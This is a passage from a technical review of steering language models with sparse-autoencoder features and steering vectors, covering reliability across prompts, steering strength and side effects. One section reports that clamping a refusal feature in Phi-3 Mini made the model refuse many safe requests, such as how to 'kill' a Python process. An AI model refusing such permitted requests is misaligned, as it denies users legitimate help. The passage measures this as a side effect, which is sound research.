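Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which hid the variation between questions. For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions.

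Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the target answer was equally often A or B, and equally often "Yes" or "No" where those were the options, but the slope still often depended on which of the two it was. They suspect that the vectors encode such surface details as well as the behaviour. If a vector partly encodes "answer B", it promotes the measured behaviour when B is the matching option and opposes it when A is, even though its effect on the logits is the same in both cases. In other datasets, the answer format explained little of the variation, and most of it remained unexplained.

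Average effects were easier to predict. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B (rank correlation 0.77). When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the average slopes still correlated with the original ones (0.89 in Llama, 0.69 in Qwen). Vectors transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not produce by itself.

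Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 36 of these datasets, again with Llama 2 7B. They built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt. On average, all seven shifted the model toward the target answer, but on about a third of the test questions the vector shifted it away. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

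For each training question, Braun and colleagues took the difference between the activations for the two answers and compared its direction with that of the average difference, which is the steering vector. Steering was stronger and reversed less often when the individual differences pointed the same way. The average did not represent most questions well when the differences scattered. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that adding a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a non-linear way. The scatter fits this explanation, but it also fits Tan and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a dataset may mix several behaviours that the model treats as separate.

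*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at standard strengths had no meaningful effect on about a quarter of prompts. Much stronger steering almost always shifted the logits but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

These results may not apply to SAE features. A steering vector is an average over hundreds of texts and probably combines several features, which could be why its effects vary between prompts. A single feature might be more reliable, since SAEs are supposed to separate such mixtures.

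### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed an active feature in many contexts and checked whether the resulting changes in the logits shared a direction. They call this method Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

For each context c, they run the model twice up to the position where it predicts the answer. In one run, they replace the residual-stream vector at that position with the SAE's reconstruction. In the other, they use the same reconstruction with feature j set to zero. Subtracting the logits gives the effect of removal:

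Δ_c = logits without j − logits with j

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error is not a separate change between them. Removing the feature always subtracts a multiple of its decoder direction d_j. If the effects point in different directions across prompts, the later layers must have caused that variation.

They keep up to 64 contexts per feature and set aside features with fewer than eight. They then scale every Δ_c to length one, which leaves its direction v_c, and average the similarity of all pairs:

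C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ v_i · v_k, summed over all pairs with i ≠ k

C is 1 if all the effects point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The two prompts in the toy example would give 0, because the change is all in "bridge" in one and all in "tea" in the other. A feature needs a C of at least 0.8 to count as having a single direction. This standard is demanding, since a feature that has exactly the same effect in 19 contexts and the opposite effect in a twentieth scores only 0.8.

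If C is too low, the method checks for other shapes in a fixed order. The effects may lie along one line but point both ways, so the feature promotes certain tokens in some contexts and suppresses them in others. They may form two to four tight clusters, each with its own direction. They may stay within a space of two, three, four or eight dimensions, or share an average direction and depart from it in only a few ways. A feature that fits none of these counts as diffuse if its effects clearly spread over many dimensions. Otherwise its geometry is undefined.

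### Copying, rules and countries

Hoang and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 12. They expected the results to depend on whether a feature was more like a value or a pointer. In programming, a value is a piece of data and a pointer refers to where the data is. Similarly, a value-like feature stands for fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt provides.

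The search for pointer-like features used four tasks. In one, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. Another assigns labels to arbitrary groups of words. A third uses rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin". The fourth is translating single words, which also requires knowledge from training. The selected features were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task and met a similar requirement across different versions of the prompt. There were 239 of them, counted once for each task and SAE type, so the same feature can appear more than once. The translation task accounts for 57.

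Only three of the 239 features had effects with a single direction. Another three had effects that stayed within a low-dimensional space, 74 had diffuse effects, and the geometry of the remaining 159 was undefined. The paper's abstract describes pointer-like effects as predominantly diffuse, which is true of the 80 features whose geometry was classified but not of all 239. The finding that few features have a single direction is firmer, because the 159 undefined features also failed the test for one.

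For value-like features, the team used questions such as which country Paris is in. A search procedure selected features that they could use together to change the model's answer about the country without changing its answers about other facts about the city. Many of these features had too few usable contexts, and the results for the rest are below.

| | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE |
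|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Single direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Some low-dimensional structure | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| One line in both directions, or several clusters | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

A copying feature has no single direction because copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising different logits. More surprisingly, single directions were also rare among the value-like features, which represent facts, making up only about 0.2% of them. Removing a feature connected with France, for example, might be expected to lower "France" and related words every time. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt determines what else changes. Removing the feature might favour a competing country in one sentence and a different language in another.

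Low-dimensional structure was much more common among value-like features than among pointer-like ones, but the number of contexts may account for part of the gap. Eight vectors can't span more than eight dimensions, so eight unrelated effects would count as an eight-dimensional structure under the published thresholds. The pointer-like features were active on nearly every example and probably had close to the maximum of 64 contexts, whereas a feature for one country's cities could have had far fewer. Comparing features with equal numbers of contexts would settle this.

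### From removing features to amplifying them

These results come from one layer, about halfway through one model. Single directions could be much more common in the last third of Gemma 2 2B, where Arad and colleagues found most of the features with high output scores.

Removing a feature also differs from amplifying it. Suppose the feature in the toy example supplies the 0.5 in h1. When h2 is 1, removing the feature leaves the "bridge" neuron off, so the logit does not change, but amplifying the feature by 1 raises the logit by 1.5. Removing a feature shows what it was contributing at its natural strength, which may be very little for many features.

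Tiny effects are a particular problem for this method because it scales every effect to length one, giving them the same weight as large ones. Hoang and colleagues keep any effect above 10⁻¹². At least in a check of their calculations, they ran the model in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, so some of the scatter could be rounding error. Amplification would make the effects larger and might show more agreement.

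The contexts tested could also make features look more consistent than they are when someone steers with them. The feature was already active in all of these contexts, and the prompts were built from a few templates, whereas the prompts that people steer can vary in many more ways. Whether amplifying a feature has more or less uniform effects than removing it is an open question, and the answer may depend on the steering strength.

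### Different logits, one behaviour

A low C does not make a feature's effect unpredictable. The measure treats all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 logits alike, while a forecast is usually about a handful of words. Imagine a feature whose removal lowers "France" by exactly 2 in every prompt and also shifts every other logit by about 0.02, in a pattern that is unrelated from one prompt to the next. Then

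C ≈ 2² / (2² + 256,000 × 0.02²) = 4 / 106.4 ≈ 0.04

This feature would fail the test by a wide margin, even though the prediction that removing it makes "France" less likely would be right every time. The effect would also be substantial, since lowering a logit by 2 divides the token's odds by about seven. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that we can't use C to distinguish a feature with a reliable effect on a few tokens from one with no reliable effect. Looking at the most affected tokens in each context would help us tell them apart.

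Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found more regular effects in a study that followed particular tokens. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, they examined features that fire on only one vocabulary item, using six models and three families of SAEs. They removed these features layer by layer and measured the logit of the token on which each one fires. The logit fell in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and experimental setting, so in this case the contexts where a feature fires usually did indicate which token's logit would fall.

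The size and persistence of the effect varied, however. Removing a feature in an early layer mainly disrupted the layers after it, while removing one in a late layer changed the output directly. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Features from two other families had a more lasting effect on the same base model. Cho and colleagues conclude that the choice of SAE family matters more than its size. A result for each layer doesn't show that a given feature works in every prompt.

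Pointer-like features need a different kind of forecast. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes vectors that make a model perform an operation, such as producing an antonym, on whatever word the prompt supplies. If the model simply added the antonym vector v to a word's representation, "hot" + v would equal "cold" and "cold" + v would equal "hot". Combining these equations gives 2v = 0, so v would be zero. The later layers must therefore use the vector as some kind of instruction that they apply to the input.

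The same vector raises "cold" in one prompt and "small" in another. These effects might look unrelated by the measure C, but the description "the model will give the opposite of the word" predicts both. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that such vectors tend to appear in middle layers and stay robust when the prompt varies. Because they come from examples of a task rather than from an SAE, they show that one fixed vector can have this kind of predictable effect, but not that SAE features commonly do.

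There is some evidence that contexts can identify such operations. Hoang and colleagues picked their pointer-like features only by where they were active. Removing all the features selected for a task lowered accuracy in every combination of task and SAE, and always by more than removing the same number of features with similar activity. In the task with arbitrary labels, removing nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the comparison sets left it at 93.6%. With the ReLU SAE, accuracy on the copying task fell by only 4.3 percentage points.

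So the contexts gave a fair idea of which task performance would drop on, even though almost none of the features had a consistent direction in the logits. This result was for whole groups of features, and Hoang and colleagues did not amplify any of them. A feature that is necessary for copying may do nothing when amplified in a prompt that contains nothing to copy.

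## Steering strength and combinations of features

A feature's effect also depends on how strongly it is steered. Researchers usually check a label at one strength, and a label that passes at that strength may fail at another. In ordinary text, a feature's activation stays between zero and some natural maximum. The later layers learned to process the feature's direction within that range, and all the contexts where the feature fires fall within it too. When steering pushes the activation above the maximum or below zero, a prediction based on those contexts is an extrapolation.

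### How an effect can reverse

Even a very simple model can respond differently to weak and strong steering. In the toy model with the words "tea", "road" and "bridge", and no later unit, each unit of strength raises the logit of "road" by 0.6 and the logit of "bridge" by 1.1. Without steering, "road" has a probability of 23%. At a strength of 1.5 it reaches just under 30%, as "tea" becomes less likely. At higher strengths "bridge" becomes dominant, and "road" falls to 12% at a strength of 5 and 1% at 10. A test at a single strength could therefore suggest either that the feature promotes "road" or that it suppresses it, depending on the strength chosen.

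When logits change in a straight line like this, the probability of token z at strength c is

p_z(c) = p_z(0) e^(c·m_z) / Σ_k p_k(0) e^(c·m_k)

where m_z is the amount that one unit of strength adds to the token's logit. A token becomes more likely as long as its m is above the average for all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with c, so most tokens eventually fall behind it.

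In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that, in a simplified transformer, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls as steering strength increases, and that the peak comes at a different strength in each context. They found the same pattern in eleven language models. Their theory also predicts that the target concept keeps gaining probability while the probabilities of individual words rise and fall, so a label that names a topic may stay accurate over a wider range of strengths than one that names a word. Their experiments mostly matched this prediction, but at some strengths punctuation became the most likely next token and the concept disappeared from the text. They steered with differences between average activations, as DiffMean does, and left SAE features to future work.

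One of their results applies to any vector added at every position. Because of normalisation, each block's update stays bounded however large the added vector is. With enough strength, the added vector therefore outweighs everything else in the stream, and the logits approach ℓ(d), the logit lens of the steering vector. In this limit the logit lens predicts the output perfectly, but the output is useless because the prompt no longer influences it.

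Raw strengths say little about how close a model is to that point. Researchers therefore measure the disturbance with two numbers, the length of the steered vector divided by the length of the original, and the cosine of the angle between them. If d is perpendicular to x and L is the length of x, then

length ratio = √(1 + (c/L)²)

cosine = 1 / length ratio

Adding a vector as long as x itself makes the result 1.41 times as long and turns it by 45 degrees.

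### The Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B

The range of useful steering strengths can be narrow. Louapre (*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, 2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's public demonstration of steering with a Golden Gate Bridge feature, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a layer 15 feature that fires on mentions of the Eiffel Tower. The feature's highest recorded activation is 4.77, and residual stream vectors at that layer have a length of about 15. Louapre added the feature's direction at strengths from 0 to about 14, and a judge model rated answers to 50 prompts on AxBench's three scales for concept, instruction and fluency.

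Below a strength of 5, the model behaved almost normally and did not mention the tower. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but its fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and repeated "E E E E E". The best compromise was 8.5, or 1.8 times the feature's natural maximum. By the formula above, this makes the stream about 15% longer and turns it by about 30 degrees. Testing only at 4 would therefore have suggested that the feature does nothing, and testing only at 14 that it makes the model repeat a letter.

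Even a strength of 8.5 did not work well for every prompt. The model's answer to "Who are you?" described it as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and was gibberish at 11. Its answer to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11. In a larger test with 400 prompts, steering at 8.5 scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, each out of 2. The harmonic mean was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for instructing the model to mention the tower. Clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding to it made mentions of the tower more frequent without further loss of fluency.

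The contexts predicted the subject of the steered text here, but the logit lens would not have. Neuronpedia's ten tokens for the feature's direction include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and none relates to Paris. Arad and colleagues' output score relies on such a list, so it would probably have missed this feature. The repeated "E" is not among the ten either. It is the first token of "Eiffel", which suggests that the later layers still shaped the output after the text had broken down.

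Anthropic's settings do not carry over to this model. Five to ten times the natural maximum would mean strengths of about 25 to 50, and Louapre found that strengths above 20 nearly always produced gibberish. The article does not explain why. Features in Claude 3 Sonnet may make up a smaller share of the residual stream at their maximum than this feature does in Llama, where it reaches about a third, but nobody outside Anthropic can check. The right strength also differs between features of the same model. Ronge and colleagues used a coefficient of 2 for their coffee feature and 15 for the one that fires on "would have". *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with close neighbours in the dictionary need less strength than isolated ones to change refusals.

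### A grid of conditions and strengths

The usual test of a label steers a single feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen systematically studied what a test at one strength can miss. They steered with a single feature, a set of features together, and random directions of matching size, each at several strengths.

They used three small chat models with public SAEs:

| Model | SAE | Layer | Features | SAE trained on | Strengths |
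|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | Qwen-Scope | 20 | 32,000 | Base model | −1,000 to 1,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Gemma Scope | 20 | 16,000 | Base model | −400 to 400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Goodfire | 19 | 65,000 | Chat model | −10 to 10 |

The Qwen and Gemma dictionaries were made for base models, which have not yet been trained on instructions and conversations, so they describe somewhat different models from the steered ones. Only the Llama SAE avoids this mismatch.

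To find features, they asked each model 20 introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and gave it 20 practical tasks, such as writing recipes. The introspective answers drew on a narrow vocabulary, such as "consciousness", "existence" and "reality" in Qwen. They ranked features by how much more active each was on answers with this vocabulary than on the others. They labeled each feature using the answers that activated it most, rather than a broad collection of text.

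### The "AI self-disclaimer" feature

One Qwen feature is labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because many of its top contexts begin with statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered it while the model answered eight questions about its identity, 12 times each at every strength. In the table, vocabulary is the proportion of distinct words in an answer, relative to the unsteered answers. An answer is intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and has a varied vocabulary.

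| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Vocabulary | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 92.7% |
| 500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Amplifying the feature lowered the disclaimer rate from 87.5% to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000. Someone who had read the label would have expected the rate to rise or, since it was already high, at least not to fall. At 500 the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, and when asked whether it was sentient, it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective vocabulary rose from 0.62 to 15.2 words per hundred. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that disclaimers and contemplation are two forms of the same direction at different strengths, and that the label covers only the disclaimers.

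At a steering strength of 500, the change of voice was fully coherent in only 12 of the 96 answers, and most of the others eventually repeated their own phrases. At 1,000, none of the text was usable, so the absence of disclaimers there is little evidence of what the feature represents.

The label may also have been a poor summary of the contexts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the four answers that activated the feature most to two instances of Claude Opus 4.7, without telling them where the answers came from. Both instances described the answers as introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth. Neither mentioned disclaimers, although two of the four answers began with one. That description would have made a contemplative voice much less surprising. The Qwen result is therefore stronger evidence against the label than against using contexts to predict what steering does.

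Two more instances labelled 12 answers written with the feature steered at 500, and both described contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic". They regard this as new information about the feature's causal role. But the 12 answers included recipes and car repairs, and steering applies a feature to every topic by design, so many features would get the same description under this procedure.

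The cleaner example is a Gemma feature with nearly the same label, covering disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Steering it at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%. It also raised the share written in a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which a reader would not expect from the label. The vocabulary was 0.98 times as varied as normal, and 88.9% of the answers were intact.

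Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen write that the "we" replaces the disclaimer, but if all the answers used "we" and 61.1% still contained a disclaimer, most of them had both. The switch to "we" came from subtracting the direction. When they amplified the Gemma feature to 100 and 200, disclaimers stayed at 97.2%, as the label implies, and decreased only at 400, where the text had become repetitive. So this case shows that a label can fail to predict what happens at negative values, but not that it fails when the feature is amplified.

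To separate a change of voice from other patterns, the pair steered two further Qwen features on six prompts and counted the answers that contained philosophical vocabulary:

| Strength | "Humans creating art" | "Metaphysical questions" |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0% | 2.8% |
| −500 | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| 500 | 98.6% | 51.4% |
| 1,000 | 91.7% | 1.4% |

The art feature's effect was nearly steady, with a small drop at the end. The metaphysics feature's effect appears to reverse at 1,000, but 88.9% of those answers were loops or jumbled words, so the philosophical vocabulary disappeared with the rest of the coherent text. Without checking text quality, this would look just like the disclaimer result.

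Llama, the model with the matching SAE, responded in a more ordinary way. Its top feature is labelled as relating to encyclopedic descriptions of what AI can do. When the feature was amplified to 5, none of the associated vocabulary appeared in the practical tasks. At 10, it appeared in 80% of recipes, 60% of explanations of car engines and 50% of instructions for changing a tyre. The text remained as varied as before, and 83.3% of these answers were intact. This effect was fairly predictable from the contexts where the feature fires, but testing only at 5 would have missed it.

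### Text that passes the usual checks

All of these judgements depend on recognising broken text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen began with a "standard detector", which flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. At a steering strength of 500, it flagged none of the disclaimer feature's answers, although their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. The detector cannot catch repetition of whole phrases. Counting distinct words can reveal this repetition but may miss other faults. In one experiment, the vocabulary was 95% as varied as normal, but the detector flagged 30.6% of answers, so the two checks work best together.

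Another common check asks how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model:

surprise = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. Surprise is an imperfect sign of nonsense because a coherent change of voice also raises it, while a repeated phrase soon becomes easy to predict. The disclaimer feature at strength 500 produced a coherent change of voice, and surprise rose to 6.8 times its normal level. Another feature made the model write strings of comma-separated words, but surprise rose to only 1.3 times normal. Discarding the most surprising texts would therefore have removed the change of voice before the comma-separated words.

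Better versions of these checks exist. Louapre measured the share of three-word sequences that an answer repeats, which correlated at −0.90 with the judge's fluency rating. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computes surprise with a system prompt for the desired behaviour in place. This should make an intended change of voice less surprising, and surprise was lowest near the best strength for two of the paper's methods. The system prompt would not help with an effect that nobody anticipated.

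The weakness of these checks also affected the search for more cases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen fixed a rule in advance and applied it to the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, generating 12,000 answers. A feature counted as a change of voice if its typical vocabulary fell at least 30 points below its peak while the detector flagged fewer than 10% of answers and surprise stayed below twice its normal level. The only feature that qualified was the one that produced words separated by commas.

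The rule could not have found the disclaimer feature either, because the feature's typical vocabulary became more common at 500. So the pair searched the same answers again for any large change in vocabulary and had the ten most promising cases reviewed. The reviewers rejected all ten as broken text. They had been told to reject by default, but labellers who did not know which answers were steered also described the steered ones as repetitive in eight of the ten cases. The art feature was among the ten, so at least some of the text behind its steady effect in the table above was incoherent.

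This search does not show that changes of voice are rare. In Qwen, strengths large enough to change the model's style also made it repeat itself, so there was no coherent text in which a second voice could appear. Gemma and Llama stay coherent under steering that changes their style, but the two researchers did not screen 50 features on either model. They do not estimate how many labels are incomplete, and their examples all come from introspective questions in small models. The study does establish that a successful test at one strength confirms a label only near that strength.

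### Three features at once

Templeton and colleagues suspected that steering needs high values because it raises one feature alone. If so, steering several features for the same concept should work better. Louapre tried this with up to eight Eiffel Tower features from four layers and found that it worked only slightly better than steering a single well-chosen one. However, the search for eight good strengths relied on noisy ratings, so a better combination may exist.

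Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined features with different labels. They took Qwen's disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder at the cosmos, scaled each direction to length one and added them together. The cosines between the three directions are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the length of the sum is

√(3 + 2(−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) ≈ 1.91

A joint strength of −500 therefore adds a vector of length 955, close to what a single feature adds at −1,000.

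Suppressing any one of the three features at −500 left answers to the practical tasks intact. When all three were suppressed, some answers kept their layout but lost their content. One recipe for tomato soup had a misspelled title, a difficulty level and a list of ingredients, with the invented code "Vc. 100+" where the details should have been. The explanation of a car engine repeated "high-pressure, and high-pressure". A strict search found invented codes in 4 of 12 recipes, 2 of 12 sets of tyre instructions and 1 of 12 answers to an introspective question.

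Someone who read the contexts of these features one at a time would find philosophy, disclaimers and the cosmos, and would have no reason to expect that a soup recipe could depend on them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the features can substitute for each other, so the damage appears only when all three are missing. They call the features "jointly necessary" for writing with real content.

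Their experiment does not quite test necessity, because they subtracted a fixed vector at every token, whether or not the features were active there. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on introspective answers than on practical ones. Unless its decoder vector is unusually long, a strength of −500 subtracts far more than the feature contributed and pushes the model in the opposite direction. Ablating all three features would show whether recipes need them.

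### Random directions of matched size

Perhaps any disturbance this large would have emptied the recipes. To find out, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with 50 random directions at −1,000 on the same six prompts. All three kinds of steering in the table below turned the residual stream by about 50 degrees and lengthened it by 50% to 58%. (The average length of Qwen's vectors implies a smaller increase for a vector of 1,000. The pair attribute the gap to shorter vectors at generated tokens, though they say they measured it on the prompts.)

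| Steering | Length ratio | Answers with invented codes | Flagged by the standard detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features at −500 | 1.50 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% |
| Philosophy feature at −1,000 | 1.57 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% |
| Random directions at −1,000 | 1.58 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% |

The difference between the three features and the random directions is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the features runs from 4.8% to 18.7%, while the interval for the random directions ends at 0.54%. Most of the six hits from random directions were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The difference between the three features and the single feature is less certain, because their intervals overlap slightly.

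Steering along random directions still damaged the answers. The standard detector flagged these answers about twice as often as those steered with the three features, and the random directions reduced the variety of the vocabulary by a third. For Qwen, the control therefore shows that the direction determines the kind of damage. Five other sets of three features, matched for size and active on practical tasks, gave a similar result. They produced no invented codes in 360 answers, but the detector flagged 8.3% to 54.2% of the answers, depending on the set.

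In Gemma, amplifying three features together at a strength of 200 broke 58.3% of the practical answers, and one soup was named "Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". Random vectors of the same length broke 1.7%. One of the three features alone broke none at 200, but the combined vector was 1.72 times as long. At 400, the single feature's vector was longer than the combined vector had been at 200, and it broke 38.9%. Much of the apparent effect of combining the features may therefore come from the vector's length.

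In the Llama experiment, suppressing three features together broke 20.8% of practical answers, and suppressing one of them equally hard broke 12.5%. With 24 answers in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Vocabulary was about equally poor in both cases. Steering by the same amount in random directions broke none of 120 answers. With amplification instead of suppression, the detector flagged no answers in either case, but the set reduced the variety of the vocabulary to 0.42 of normal and the single feature only to 0.79.

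## Effects on behaviour the feature was not chosen for

When Durmus and colleagues amplified a feature for gender bias awareness, Claude 3 Sonnet's age bias also rose. A feature's label can correctly describe the intended effect of steering without indicating such side effects. Whether a reader could foresee them depends on their cause, and the main possible causes are overlap, association and damage.

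### Overlap, association and damage

A feature's decoder direction may overlap with the directions of other features. If the unit vectors d and e are the directions of the steered feature and another feature, adding cd moves the residual stream by c(d·e) along e. With a strength c of 10 and a cosine d·e of 0.3, steering causes an unintended shift of 3 units along e. The contexts where the steered feature fires may not show this overlap, but anyone with the SAE's weights can compute the cosine.

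Alternatively, the model may associate two behaviours because they often occurred together in its training text. Steering a feature for one would then change both, even if the feature's direction did not overlap with any other feature's. A reader who knows the subject might be able to predict the second behaviour from the first.

Or the push may simply be too large. Any vector of that length would then do similar damage, and the contexts would be irrelevant.

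Three experiments can tell these explanations apart. The table shows whether the side effect should appear in each.

| Explanation | Random direction of the same length | Written instruction with the same aim | Same feature with the overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | No | No | No |
| Association | No | Yes | Yes |
| Damage | Yes | No | Yes |

Removing the overlap means steering with d − (d·e)e instead of d. The results may not fit the table neatly, because several explanations can be true at once and a model may store associated concepts as similar directions. If it does, a written instruction would produce the side effect and removing the overlap would eliminate it.

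### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes two side effects of steering one feature, which probably have different causes. The team, from EleutherAI and Microsoft, trained an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini. Because they doubted that labels would predict the effects of steering, they looked for a refusal feature by giving the model one request that it would refuse. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens of its answer. They then clamped candidates to 12 on 250 test questions and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals of unsafe requests.

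The table compares this feature with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety, and with attention steering, which makes some attention heads put more weight on that prompt. Wild Guard and XSTest contain safe and unsafe requests, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Unsafe requests refused, Wild Guard | Safe requests refused, Wild Guard / XSTest | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
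|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 / 21.6 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 / 55.2 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 / 71.5 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 / 36.4 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 / 45.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Much of the rise in refusals of safe requests probably happens because the model associates being careful with refusing anything that sounds dangerous. XSTest's safe requests include a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. The system prompt alone made the model refuse more of these safe requests than amplifying the feature did, which suggests that the model makes this association. Someone who knew that the feature fires during refusals could have predicted this side effect.

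Steering also made the model less accurate on exam questions, while the system prompt caused almost no loss of accuracy. The team found no refusals in the benchmarks, so refusals don't explain the loss. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the steered model picked C far more often than any other answer. With the feature at 12, it was as accurate as if it had guessed on three quarters of the questions and answered the rest as usual.

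Attention steering adds no decoder direction, but it reduced accuracy about as much as clamping the feature to 10 did, and the model refused unsafe requests at nearly the same rate. The overlap between this feature and others is therefore not needed to explain a loss of that size. A strong tendency to refuse may make a model worse at exams, since the system prompt changed refusals of unsafe requests much less than the other methods did.

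A second feature makes that unlikely. It came from the same refused request, but amplifying it made the model mention Western philosophy whatever the question. Accuracy fell again, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature, and the model wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The paper's abstract suggests that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general abilities, but the philosophy result suggests that steering itself damages the model. That explanation fits the results best, although the team did not test it directly by steering with random directions.

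The trade-off also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 reduced MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%. (The paper gives 60.65% both for this model's accuracy on GSM8K and for its refusals of safe XSTest requests, so one of those figures may be a copying error.)

### Fourteen styles of answer

Sprejer and colleagues tested the side effects of steering with a wider range of behaviours. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a description such as "be funny", it writes examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and sets a steering value for each feature. It therefore selects features by where they fire, and may steer several at once.

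Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters were asked to answer 171 MMLU questions in 14 styles, reasoning in writing before choosing an answer. A judge model rated each response out of 5 for how well it showed the style and how coherent it was. Each cell below gives the style score, coherence score and accuracy.

| Method | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 2.78 / 4.57 / 64.1% | 3.09 / 4.95 / 85.5% |
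| Written instruction | 2.98 / 4.63 / 66.2% | 3.11 / 4.95 / 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 / 2.24 / 46.3% | 3.57 / 3.89 / 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 / 2.52 / 52.9% | 3.33 / 4.41 / 79.0% |

The written instruction did not reduce accuracy, but it barely changed the style, so this comparison can't rule out an association between the style and lower accuracy. But in the bottom row, adding the instruction to Auto Steer strengthened the smaller model's style and raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. If being funny or emotional made a model worse at exams, a stronger style should have lowered accuracy further. Sprejer and colleagues also attribute the lower accuracy to the steering mechanism rather than the styles.

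These harmful side effects would have been hard to predict from the contexts. Steering the smaller model to be "educational and accessible" reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, roughly chance, although most people would expect a teacher's style to do no harm. Some of this drop may be due to formatting, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong.

The drop in accuracy also varied a lot between styles. The smaller model still got about 61% right when Auto Steer made it concise, diplomatic or persuasive. Its unsteered answers were already diplomatic, so Auto Steer may have needed to add only a short vector for that style. Comparing the lengths of the added vectors would show whether the drop in accuracy depends simply on vector length.

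### Related behaviours and misleading passages

Exam scores reveal general damage, but they can miss changes in behaviour closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate three kinds of specificity, meaning the extent to which steering changes only what it should. General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity concerns a related behaviour that ought to stay the same. Robustness specificity asks whether that related behaviour also survives on unusual or misleading inputs. For each measure m, they subtract the unsteered model's result from the steered model's:

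Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model)

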